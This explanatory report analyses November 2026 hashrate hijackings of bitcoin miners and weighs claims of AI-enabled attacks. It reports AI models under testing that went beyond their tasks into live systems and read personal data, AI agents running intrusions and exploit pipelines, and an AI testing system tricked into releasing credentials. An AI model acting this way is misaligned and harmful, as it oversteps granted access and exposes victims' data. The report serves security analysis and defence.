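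| 20 November | Mostly Europe | 4 | 1,050–1,600 sites, 0.6–1.9 EH/s | 6–49 minutes |

The smallest entry has some of the best evidence, because a miner recorded the traffic packet by packet on 16 November, which let Braiins see what the impostor had sent. The recording covers only three machines, and others may have been affected at the same time.

In the security newsletter *Risky Bulletin*, Cimpanu (2026) dates the start of the attacks to 20 November, but the table lists 20 episodes before that date. The earliest came a week before the Commander attack.

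On 20 November more than a thousand sites, spread over hundreds of networks, lost their connection in the same second. Equipment failures at so many separate owners would not coincide like that. A fault at Braiins could have produced the same pattern, and the company has an interest in ruling that out, but other evidence supports its account. According to the Russian news report *Биткоин-майнеров обокрали, даже не взламывая их оборудование* (Antipov, 2026), the legitimate owner of the affected addresses confirmed that it had not announced the suspicious route and that the diverted connections had never reached its network. Outsiders can check some of this because records of route announcements are public. Luxor has published nothing comparable about Commander.

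On the evening of 20 November, an internet provider blocked the network that was spreading the false route, and it did not reappear. But Braiins found similar announcements for addresses where other large pools have servers, and some were still visible on 22 November. As Antipov notes, thousands of unrelated services share those addresses, so the announcements don't prove that the pools were the target. If they were, the table understates the campaign, since Braiins presumably has detailed records only for its own pool's customers.

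### Many small losses

Most of these mining sites must have been tiny. Dividing the highest hashrate recorded on 20 November by the lowest number of sites gives an average of 1.8 PH/s, or about seven S21 XP mining machines. The Latin American figures give an average of at most 1.5 PH/s. If a few of the sites were large, the rest were even smaller than these averages.

It is unclear how much the attacker earned. EconoTimes' *Braiins Says BGP Campaign Affected More Than 1,000 Mining Sites* (2026) puts the diverted rewards below $17,000 and appears to attribute the figure to Braiins, without explaining where it comes from. Antipov reports that Braiins disclosed no losses.

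The table does allow a rough check. Suppose that each of the 23 episodes in Latin America and Europe had reached the highest hashrate in its row and lasted for the longest time:

(19 × 174 PH/s × 3 hours + 4 × 1,900 PH/s × 49 minutes) ÷ 24 hours ≈ 672 PH/s-days.

That much work was worth about $20,000 at the mid-November hashprice of $30, or $16,800 at $25, a little below the price at the end of the month. The reported figure may therefore be an upper limit calculated this way, in which case the attacker probably earned much less. The lowest values in each row give a total of about $320.

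Even the upper limit is less than half of the estimated $42,000 that Luxor's customers lost. But it covers only the recorded episodes, and Cimpanu reports that the attacker hit several mining services.

The loss was hardly noticeable for the average victim. An episode of 49 minutes at 1.9 EH/s would have diverted about $1,900, or less than $2 per site. An affected owner would have lost 3.4% of a day's income. Braiins' *Hashrate Robbery* (2020) had warned that a careful thief could take 1% or 2% of a miner's work and the owner couldn't tell this from ordinary underperformance. It also mentioned miners in several countries who strongly suspected this was happening to them, but offered no measurements.

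As in the Luxor case, the machine runs at full speed but the owner's usual pool shows no hashrate. The owner can tell the two attacks apart by checking the machine's settings, because the Commander attack changed the pool and payout address there, while a route hijacking leaves them unchanged.

Some operators noticed changes to their pool settings a few days before the Commander attack. The Latin American episodes can't explain those changes, even though the timing roughly fits, because route hijacking doesn't change settings.

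### The 2014 precedent

Someone had done much the same thing twelve years earlier. In *BGP Hijacking for Cryptocurrency Profit*, a report for the security company Dell SecureWorks, Litke and Stewart (2014) documented false routes affecting 51 networks at 19 internet providers and estimated that the hijacker had earned $83,000. The hijacker collected Dogecoin and other currencies as well as bitcoin, though the total is often described as stolen bitcoin, including in Virus Bulletin's headline. The estimate is incomplete because data were missing for two weeks.

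The false routes began on 3 February 2014. The first public complaint that Litke and Stewart cite came on 22 March, when a Bitcoin forum user described suspicious activity. Over several weeks, one victim lost 8,000 Dogecoins, then worth a few dollars.

Litke and Stewart traced every false announcement to a single router at a Canadian provider. They suspected an employee, a former employee whose password still worked, or an outside hacker. They sent their evidence to a neighbouring provider on 9 May. The announcements stopped three days later, but the provider didn't disclose who was responsible.

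Their report recommended encrypted connections with certificate checks, which is still the advice today. But it also called the overall threat "minimal", because networks must set up links to one another by hand and don't connect to strangers without a reason. That assessment may help explain why so little changed. Braiins says the industry for years considered the attack rare enough to tolerate. Few owners have much reason to reconfigure their machines when the typical victim loses a couple of dollars.

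### The remedies

Owners can protect the connection in two main ways:

- **Stratum V2**, the successor to V1, makes the pool prove its identity cryptographically. It also uses authenticated encryption, which hides the contents of messages and exposes any attempt to alter them.
- **Stratum V1 over TLS** keeps the old protocol but puts it inside the kind of encrypted connection that websites use. The machine must check the pool's certificate and confirm that it belongs to the right server.

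That check is essential because without it, a miner could make an encrypted connection to the impostor. Antipov reports that Braiins tested seven firmware implementations and that two common ones accepted invalid certificates. Owners who had turned on TLS on machines running either one could reasonably have thought they were protected, but they would still have been exposed.

Older machines that support neither option can connect through a proxy, a small program on the owner's local network. They connect to the proxy over plain V1, and the proxy makes the secure connection across the internet.

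Backup pools need the same protection. A machine that loses its main pool switches to the next one on its list, and if that connection is plain V1, the machine is no longer protected.

None of this prevents the false route. A protected machine whose traffic is diverted rejects the impostor and, unless it can reach a backup pool, stops earning until the route is corrected. The attacker gets nothing, so has little reason to try. Preventing the diversion is up to internet providers. Some rejected the November routes by using RPKI, a set of cryptographic records of which network may announce which addresses. Many others don't check these records, and a miner can't do it for them.

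Braiins has a commercial interest in this advice. Its pool supports both V2 and TLS, it makes firmware, and it released a free proxy on the same day as its warning. It has promoted V2 since at least 2020. The advice is still sound. Litke and Stewart recommended certificate checks years before Braiins had V2 to promote, and owners can get the same protection from any pool and firmware that implement it properly.

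### How the two hijackings compare

| | Commander attack | Route hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Point of control | Pool settings, through fleet-management software | Network path between machine and pool |
| Known dates | 14–15 November | 7–20 November |
| Peak hashrate | About 13 EH/s, by CoreX's figure | 1.9 EH/s |
| Victims | Just over a dozen accounts, averaging perhaps 1 EH/s | Up to 1,600 sites at once, averaging under 2 PH/s |
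| Value of diverted work | About $42,000, estimated | At most about $20,000 in the recorded episodes |
| Remedy | Patch Commander and restore the settings | Stratum V2, or V1 over TLS with certificate checks |
| Claimed role of AI | Luxor blames an AI-enabled attack | None |

Nobody appears to have publicly linked the two cases or attributed the route hijacking to AI. CoinLab's *Braiins* (2026) and the EconoTimes article mention neither Luxor nor AI, although both outlets had covered the Commander breach less than two weeks earlier. Cimpanu doesn't connect the routes with AI either, though the same issue of the newsletter attributes a breach at the College Board, an American education organization, to an "AI-assisted attacker".

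These outlets' silence about AI is only weak evidence that the attacker worked without it. They mostly relied on Braiins, and routing records wouldn't show whether someone had used a language model to plan the attack. But the 2014 hijacker didn't have today's AI systems, so the method alone gives no reason to suspect that AI was used.

The same people could have carried out both attacks, since the dates overlap and the motive is the same. But there is no positive evidence that they did, and the methods require different kinds of access. Antipov reports that in at least one of the route hijackings, the attacker collected the rewards through an account at another large public pool, which Braiins says played no part in the attack. That pool might help settle whether the same people were responsible by checking if the account's payouts lead to the address that CoreX identified in the Luxor case.

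Stratum V2, the remedy for the false routes, would not have stopped the Luxor hijack, even if every Luxor customer had been using it. Its certificate check confirms that a machine has reached the pool in its settings, but the attackers had changed those settings. The attackers' settings named OCEAN, a real pool, so the machines would have verified that they had reached OCEAN, encrypted the connection, and mined for the attackers.

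A flawless version of Commander would not have helped the miners in Brazil or Europe either. Their pool settings were already correct, so the feature that automatically restores altered settings would have had nothing to restore.

Firewalls have a similar limitation. A site that allows connections only to its usual pool's addresses would have blocked the traffic to OCEAN, provided that the intruder couldn't also change the firewall. In November's route hijackings the machines were contacting the right address, so the same rule would have let them through. (One of the 2014 victims did recover by blocking the hijacker's server, but that server had an address of its own.)

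An alarm at the pool would work in both cases if it went off whenever an account's hashrate dropped while its machines reported full speed. But it can only limit the damage, and a six-minute episode may end before anyone reads the alert. Luxor customers whose machines still use plain V1 need both remedies, because the Commander patch did not secure their connections to the pool.

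## What "AI-enabled attack" means, and what has been shown here

Nick Hansen blamed the Commander hijack on a "sophisticated AI-enabled vector". In security, a vector is the route an attacker takes into a system, so he was probably describing how the attackers got in rather than what they did once inside. He didn't explain how they had used AI. His phrase could describe an attacker who asked a chatbot to fix a script or a program that broke into Luxor by itself.

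### Four jobs an AI system can do in an attack

The most ordinary use of AI in an attack is to help a person write code or messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware. Everyone in that sample was an AI user, so the figure doesn't show how common AI is among attackers in general.

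An AI system can also search software for a flaw that would let an intruder in. Turning the flaw into a working attack tool, called an exploit, is a separate job, because many flaws are useless in practice.

Finally, an AI system can run the intrusion. Software called an agent lets a model issue commands, read the results and decide what to try next, while a person checks in occasionally. In an early case, discovered in September 2025, attackers tried to get into about 30 organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's statement that the attackers had used AI "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves".

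AI can do one of these jobs without doing the others, so each needs its own evidence. An AI agent can run an intrusion with a stolen password and no software flaw, and a person can manually exploit a flaw that AI found.

| What the AI did | What would show it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a person write code or messages | The attacker's conversations with the AI system | Tidy code or fluent English |
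| Found the flaw | Records of a search that led to this flaw before the attack | The flaw was new or obscure |
| Built the exploit | Drafts and tests that match what the victim recovered | The exploit appeared soon after the flaw became public |
| Ran the intrusion | An agent's own records, matched to the victim's logs | Speed alone, or activity at all hours |

### Where the evidence comes from

An AI provider's account records are the most direct source, because they contain the attacker's requests and the model's replies. But they can point to an innocent customer if the attacker used stolen API keys, the codes that programs use to reach an AI service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who worked entirely on stolen keys for a month. There are no provider records if the attacker uses an open-weight model, which anyone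 can download and run on their own computer.

A victim's logs record what an intruder did, but rarely whether a person or a program chose each step. They can still be very detailed. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, published a timeline of a July 2026 intrusion by an AI agent and reconstructed about 17,600 of its actions, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Those logs weren't the only way to identify the agent, because it had been running in OpenAI's own evaluation software.

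Without that kind of outside knowledge, signs of AI in the logs can mislead investigators. SecuriTricks' *Untangling a Linux Incident With an OpenAI Twist* (2026) summarizes a case in which the legitimate user of a compromised computer tried to fix it with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while the intruders were still active. Codex's commands resembled an attacker's and set off security alerts. An investigator who noticed only that an AI had typed the commands could easily have attributed them to the intruders.

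If intruders leave behind a tool that connects to an AI model and contains instructions for it, investigators know the attackers had AI available. They still need the tool's records to show which parts of the attack the tool carried out.

Speed is the weakest sign of AI use, because an ordinary script can work faster than an AI-driven attack, since it doesn't have to wait for a model to answer. Still, AI does seem to make intrusions faster. Anthropic describes an attacker who went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In an advisory of 15 October, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, reported that AI tools had cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours.

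Quick adaptation would be better evidence of AI. When a script meets an error its author didn't expect, it usually stops or repeats the mistake. A person can work out an alternative but needs time. An agent may try something sensible within seconds, then adapt just as quickly on a completely different system. Hundreds of such recoveries over many hours would be hard to explain without AI, but a handful could come from a script whose author had prepared for common errors.

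### Other cases, and how much each victim or investigator disclosed

In August 2026 Boltz, a service that moves bitcoin between the main network and two faster payment systems, suspended all swaps indefinitely. It blamed a growing wave of AI-assisted attacks that its small team couldn't keep up with, according to the newsletter Bitcoin News. There were no reports of users losing money, but the shutdown disrupted wallets that relied on Boltz, including Aqua and Bull Bitcoin. The newsletter doesn't indicate how Boltz knew that its attackers were using AI. More people using ordinary tools could also cause a sudden rise in attacks, so the rise alone wouldn't show that AI was involved.

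The same week, attackers exploited a flaw in BTCPay Server, free software that businesses use to accept bitcoin. They stole credentials and then funds, reportedly nearly 2 bitcoin (about $130,000 at the time) from around 71 victims. In its introduction, Bitcoin News calls this and the Boltz case "AI-powered attacks", but its summary of what BTCPay Server confirmed covers the flaw, the theft and the update users needed, without mentioning AI. The label may therefore be the newsletter's own. Bitcoin News didn't apply it to the week's largest theft by far, of more than 2,000 bitcoin from owners of Coldcard key-storage devices.

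Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments for police forces and businesses, was more specific about its attacker. On 30 October, it said that it had detected someone using "offensive agentic techniques" to get into its systems and internal tools that month (Chainalysis, 2026). "Agentic" suggests that an AI agent ran at least part of the intrusion. But Martin (2026) pointed out in *Chainalysis warns all users hit in cyber breach involving ‘agentic’ techniques* that the company hadn't explained the phrase or explicitly blamed an AI agent for the breach. It had also told customers about "an industry-wide rise in AI-driven cyberattacks", which encouraged them to make the connection. The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026) attributed a simpler claim to Chainalysis, that it had suffered "an agentic cyberattack".

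The harm was serious, and Chainalysis at first underestimated it. On 30 October, with outside experts already helping to investigate, it said it had found no evidence that the intruder had reached credentials or session tokens, the temporary passes that keep a user logged in. On 4 November it announced that the breach had exposed names, usernames, live tokens and password hashes (scrambled passwords) for all its users. It also shut down some services.

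CERT-In made a broader claim about AI in early November, when it warned of an escalating campaign it calls Crafty Falcon. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the attackers use publicly available AI platforms that write customized scripts, adapt malware to the target's responses and carry out much of the attack with minimal human intervention. The attacks have led to unauthorized transfers of money, and the victims include financial companies that had already made repairs after earlier warnings. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) reports that the campaign has also targeted cryptocurrency exchanges. The newspaper's headline refers to a "gang", but Crafty Falcon is the name of the campaign, and several groups could be using the same platforms.

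CERT-In's October advisory helps explain where such claims come from. It describes a financially motivated campaign, probably the same one, that the agency studied through forensic analysis and its own searches for intruders. CERT-In can compare several victims, and because the attack platforms are public, it can look for known tools instead of inferring the use of AI from an attack's speed. Unlike a victim, it also has no breach of its own to excuse. Outsiders have to take its forensic work largely on trust, but that work is a much better basis for a claim about AI than a victim's first impression.

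The advisory also covers intrusions that nobody intended as attacks. AI companies told CERT-In that models they were testing had gone beyond their assigned tasks and entered live Indian systems, where they read business records and personal data. The evidence of AI involvement in these cases is strong because the companies had reviewed their own models' activity and had little reason to invent an embarrassing story. None of the affected organizations had noticed the intrusions, so a victim that finds no evidence of AI may be unable to detect it.

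Anthropic's September report, the most detailed, describes "automated exploit foundries", in which AI agents look for flaws and build exploits around the clock. One group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, used Claude to look for flaws in security software and network equipment. The agents wrote exploits, tested them on the group's own copies of the products, and revised the ones that failed. One of these operations turned up more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, and the group obtained working exploits for several families of equipment.

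CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the foundry as run by Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, so the group wasn't made up of complete beginners.

The group targeted about fifty organizations. It took student data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic doesn't trace any of these three intrusions to an exploit from the foundry, and says the group sometimes got in through weak or stolen passwords. There is therefore stronger evidence that AI found flaws and built exploits than that those exploits caused the harm.

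Anthropic could see what its models did, while Boltz and Chainalysis normally couldn't see what an attacker's AI did. But Anthropic's report contains summaries, not the underlying conversations, and covers cases chosen as "the most notable and novel", so they don't show what a typical attack looks like. Anthropic also has mixed interests, since it is admitting that criminals made good use of its product while advertising how capable the product is and how well the company catches them. In July, Microsoft had described the same method of delivering malware as in a different case in the report, a Russian espionage operation, which gives that case some outside confirmation. Anthropic cites nothing similar for the foundry.

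The attackers in all the cyber cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no such misuse of its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. If AI did help someone break into Commander, it needn't have been secret or especially advanced.

### How far to believe Hansen

Luxor is much better placed than any outsider to judge what happened. Its logs might show an intruder testing one route after another and adapting within seconds. It could have recovered one of the attacker's tools, or an AI provider could have contacted it, as providers contacted CERT-In. Luxor could even have direct records of the AI's work. Anthropic reports that criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, stole AI keys from their victims and used them to continue their attacks. If that happened here, the activity would appear on Luxor's own AI account.

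This type of attack has also happened before. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a company that supplied online software and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the affiliate's work. Commander offers attackers a similar opportunity because it gives one supplier access to many customers' machines. This makes Hansen's account plausible, but the opportunity would be just as attractive to a person with a stolen password.

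Luxor has published no evidence for the claim, though. The public details of the hijack cover only what happened after the attackers got in, and the attackers needed no AI for that part. Commander's bulk commands are built to redirect many machines quickly, so the redirection of 64,000 machines in a short time doesn't show that AI was used.

The timing doesn't show whether AI was used either. The hijack reportedly began on a Saturday night in the United States, and IANS reports that the Crafty Falcon attackers increasingly choose weekends and holidays. But human criminals also choose those times because fewer people are watching.

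Hansen made his claim within about a day, before Luxor had finished examining the incident. He may have had conclusive evidence by then, such as a recovered tool. But Chainalysis got the extent of its own breach wrong after investigating for longer, with outside help, and AI's role is usually harder to establish than which records an intruder opened. The EconoTimes headline suggests that its article describes AI's role, but the article reports only that Hansen connected AI with the diversion.

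He also had a reason to favor the AI explanation, since a company looks less careless if it lost to a sophisticated AI than if somebody guessed a password. He may still have been sincere, because people who have just been hacked can easily overestimate the attacker.

"Sophisticated" is the more doubtful half of his phrase. Anthropic argues that AI lets people with little skill carry out attacks that used to require experts, so a complex attack no longer implies an expert attacker. In its study of banned accounts, the most dangerous users stood out more for how they organized the AI's work than for their technical skill. CERT-In found conventional weaknesses behind all the AI-agent incidents it had recently observed. So an AI agent might have broken into Commander through a weakness that Luxor should have fixed long before.

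The claim's credibility depends on what Hansen meant. The attackers may well have used AI for something, even if only to write a script, but that would be true of many attacks by late 2026 and would explain very little about this one. AI could plausibly have found a flaw in Commander or built the exploit. The word "vector" fits this reading best, but no public evidence supports it. The idea that an AI agent ran the whole intrusion goes further than anything Hansen is reported to have said.

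His reference to a "vector" that AI "enabled" could also mean that an AI system was the way in. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker tricked an AI company's automated testing system into handing over credentials. Nothing public suggests that this happened at Luxor.

Luxor's technical report, once published, could settle much of this by stating which job the AI did and what kind of evidence showed it.

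### What difference it makes to defenders

Whether or not AI was involved, customers first have to restore their settings and replace any password or key that the intruders could have seen. CERT-In found that victims who made incomplete repairs were attacked again within days, on a larger scale.

If AI found the flaw, customers have more reason to worry about the next one, because whoever ran the search could repeat it on the patched version of Commander, or on a competitor's product, without hiring anybody. Switching suppliers would then protect customers less than it seems to. It would make more sense for them to limit what any fleet-management program can do to their income.

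An agent that can run an intrusion would also leave defenders less time. Even Luxor's two-hour patch came after the attackers had redirected the machines, so a control that applied before the change took effect would have helped more. For example, a site could require a second person to approve any new pool account, or delay the change by several hours. The approval has to happen somewhere an intruder in Commander can't reach, perhaps at a firewall that blocks unfamiliar pools.

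If the attackers didn't use AI, ordinary criminals could exploit the flaw, and others may have found it before they did. Luxor would then have more reason to investigate the operators' reports of similar changes days earlier. Customers who had spent money on defences against AI might have done better to check who in their own company could change pool settings.

Since nobody outside Luxor knows which of these is true, owners would do best to choose defences that don't depend on the answer. Software that looks for known malware is a poor choice, because the Russian group in Anthropic's report had agents that automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product recognized it. But a hashrate thief has to send the work somewhere new, however the malware is rewritten. An alarm that goes off whenever a machine starts working for an unfamiliar account would catch the theft whether an AI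 agent or an employee with a grudge was behind it.

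## The "dark forest" warning, premise by premise

Nick Hansen's warning is about every business, so it doesn't depend on how the attackers got into Commander. It could be true even if they broke into Luxor with a stolen password.

### From the novel to Ethereum

The phrase comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin, who uses it to explain why humanity has never heard from anyone else in the universe. In the novel, every civilization wants to survive, and resources are finite. None can be sure that a stranger is peaceful, or that a weaker stranger won't soon overtake it. The safest course is therefore to hide, and to destroy any civilization that reveals its position. Liu compares each civilization to an armed hunter creeping through a dark forest, hoping that nobody has noticed.

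In *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020), who both worked at the investment firm Paradigm, applied the idea to Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as payments. Somebody had sent valuable tokens to a program by mistake, and anyone who noticed could withdraw them, but for about eight hours nobody did. Trying to withdraw them was risky because a transaction waits in a public queue before it becomes final, and bots watch that queue for anything profitable. A bot can copy the transaction, put in its own address and pay a higher fee to go first. Robinson and Konstantopoulos tried to disguise their withdrawal, but a bot took the money anyway. The essay shares the novel's rule that discovery by advanced predators "means inevitable death", as Blockcast's *The “Dark Forest” of Ethereum* puts it.

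The metaphor suits that queue better than it suits a company. The lost tokens were safe while nobody drew attention to them, but a business has to draw attention to itself. Customers must be able to find its website and log in, and Commander's cloud has to accept connections from mining sites. A company can only offer fewer ways in, which doesn't make it harder to find. On 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on cyberattacks, told them to expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

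Attackers also have little to fear from one another. In the novel, a hunter who fires may give away his own position, so even the strong hide. Two thieves may compete for the same victim, but neither is likely to destroy the other just for being detected. Victims, unlike Liu's civilizations, can also talk safely. CoreX publicly warned other operators while the hijack was under way, and there is no sign that this made it a target.

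Most attackers also don't want to destroy what they find. The Commander hijackers needed the machines to keep running. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Without the hiding and the mutual fear, the metaphor is reduced to the claim that automated predators find weaknesses quickly, which can be tested.

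### Hansen's argument

Hansen's case has four premises:

1. Any substantial business, especially in crypto, is "inundated" with AI-enabled attacks.
2. Abliterated models probe every exposed system around the clock. (These are open-weight models that someone has altered so that they no longer refuse requests.)
3. When an attacker finds a small flaw, it becomes a large one almost at once.
4. All of this speeds up as models improve and attackers multiply.

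He uses these premises to argue that defenders must run unrestricted models themselves. Some of the premises could be true even if others are false, and the second is much more specific than the rest.

### How many attacks, and on whom

The NCSC hears from many victims, so it can judge the first premise better than a single company can. In late November it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with incidents in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out an intrusion. Developers originally built these programs for authorized security tests. Artex, the framework that gets the most attention, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups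 use it.

But the agency gave no numbers, and a marked rise from a handful of attacks could still leave the total small. Earlier statements were also more cautious. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws.

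The increase may have come during the autumn. Existing attackers may also have switched to AI tools, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise sharply while the total barely changed. But Google's figures suggest real growth. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the number of exploitations rose by almost 100%. Google and the British officials may be counting different things. A flaw adds one to a list of exploited flaws whether attackers use it against one company or a thousand, but it adds far more to a count of incidents in the second case.

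Even a direct count of attacks can mislead. The security firm VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records program, in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports more than 1,000 attacks on them in 23 days, all from 12 internet addresses. A clinic with those logs could truthfully say it was inundated, although a dozen people or fewer might have been responsible. The count also doesn't show whether the attackers used AI.

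The largest crypto loss publicly tied to AI dates from April 2026. Hackers believed to be linked to North Korea stole nearly $600 million in two thefts, about 14,000 times the estimated loss at Luxor. They used AI to choose targets and design exploits, according to the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, as cited in ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Target $130 Billion Crypto Sector*. One platform failed afterwards, and investors fled another.

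Losses on that scale explain why crypto attracts capable attackers, but they don't measure how often a typical crypto company is attacked, because two thefts can make up most of a year's losses. There appears to be no public count of AI-assisted attacks on crypto businesses, so the "especially" in Hansen's premise rests on motive and individual cases.

The premise is probably true if "attacks" means attempts, because any company with a public server sees many of them. No measurement supports the stronger reading, that AI drives most of these attempts.

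### Who is doing the probing

Round-the-clock probing is older than today's AI. For decades, attackers have run simple scripts that can try one known flaw against millions of addresses. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws and their exploitation, tracks what attackers try against decoy systems. In the first week of September 2026, attackers were still trying flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Simple scripts can't analyze what they find. A program that could detect something unfamiliar and work out how to use it would be new.

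Attackers have such programs, but it is unclear how many run on abliterated models. The NCSC attributes the programs' low cost to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", and the resellers can supply closed models. The criminals in Anthropic's September report used Claude, which nobody outside Anthropic can download. An attacker with an open-weight model may not need to alter it. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open-weight models on hacking tasks, the models' safeguards hardly interfered.

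Those tests, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, are also the best guide to what an abliterated model could do. AISI used two kinds:

- **Short tasks.** On 70 separate hacking problems, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.
- **Whole networks.** On simulated company networks, where a model has to string many steps together, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months old and hadn't been among the best even then.

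AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It tested fewer networks than short tasks and treats the network result as weaker evidence. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models when AISI and its US counterpart assessed it in July.

A gap of a few months mattered a good deal in mid-2026. One of the simulated networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and no one defending it. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, kept pace with a strong closed model until step 11 and then stalled, about a third of the way through. A criminal who helped it past the difficult steps could have gone further, and AISI thinks its setup led it to slightly underestimate the open models.

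Cost limits the probing too. AISI estimates that a long run on one of its networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older closed models. Attacking a thousand companies at those rates would cost $46,000 or $1,190, which a criminal group could easily afford. Attacking a million exposed systems would cost $46 million with GLM-5.2, the better model, and repeating that daily would be impractical. Attackers would spend less if they searched the whole internet with ordinary scanners and used AI only on systems that looked promising.

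So a company should expect AI to examine, perhaps repeatedly, any system that a scanner marks as interesting. The evidence doesn't support the literal claim that abliterated models probe everything all the time.

### How quickly a flaw becomes a breach

The third premise combines two speeds: how soon attackers start using a flaw, and how soon they turn a small foothold into serious damage.

The published figures on the first premise look contradictory. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's finding that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). That would put the median under a week, so the two companies can't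 be measuring the same flaws in the same way.

A third figure counts from a later point, the public release of a proof of concept, or sample attack code. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that 88% of attacks for which such code was available began within 48 hours of its release. This suggests that attackers move within days once somebody has written the code for them, and can take months otherwise. AI should shorten the slow cases most, because it can write that code. The drop from 120 days to 80 fits this explanation, though other causes could have produced it.

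The OpenEMR decoys show both speeds. VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in the program on 8 November 2026, and attackers were exploiting five of them within 24 hours. They stole database credentials and installed a hidden way back in.

During security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta strayed into real systems, mostly getting in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. The NCSC says AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Together with the three-hour takeover Anthropic described and CERT-In's similar findings, this is good evidence that a minor lapse can become serious within hours.

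Still, these figures cover only the flaws that attackers exploited, which are a minority, and much of what looks like fast exploitation is not real. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck's reviewers had checked over 17,800 public exploit samples and write-ups by mid-August. At that pace they would check about 28,000 in the year, roughly 40% more than in 2025. AI was driving the increase. But the most common reason for rejecting an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub was that it contained no attack code, and fakes were common for well-known flaws.

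Fast attacks aren't necessarily stealthy. The NCSC found that current AI attack frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future ones may be quieter. It also found that attackers weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The publication figures may have little bearing on Luxor, because nobody is known to have published a flaw in Commander before the attack. The hijackers also didn't have to expand a small foothold step by step, because bulk commands were available.

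### Better models and more attackers

The evidence that models are getting better at hacking is very strong. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it.

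GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI puts the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra at $168.

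Going from no successes to 12 out of 12 makes the improvement look more sudden than it probably was. A model attempting a long attack fails if it gets stuck on any one step. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and the model can't retry. If it has a 90% chance of success at each step, it finishes 4% of the time, but at 99% it finishes 74% of the time. The security company Irregular, which tests models on real software and hardware, found a less abrupt change. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any in the top "Elite" class.

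Three conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real target:

1. **AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.** The public versions are supposed to refuse such work.
2. **Nobody was defending the network.** The models could make as much noise as they liked, and noise is the main weakness of the AI attacks that the NCSC has seen.
3. **A setup error gave the models extra access at the start.** They might have succeeded without it, but these runs can't show how often.

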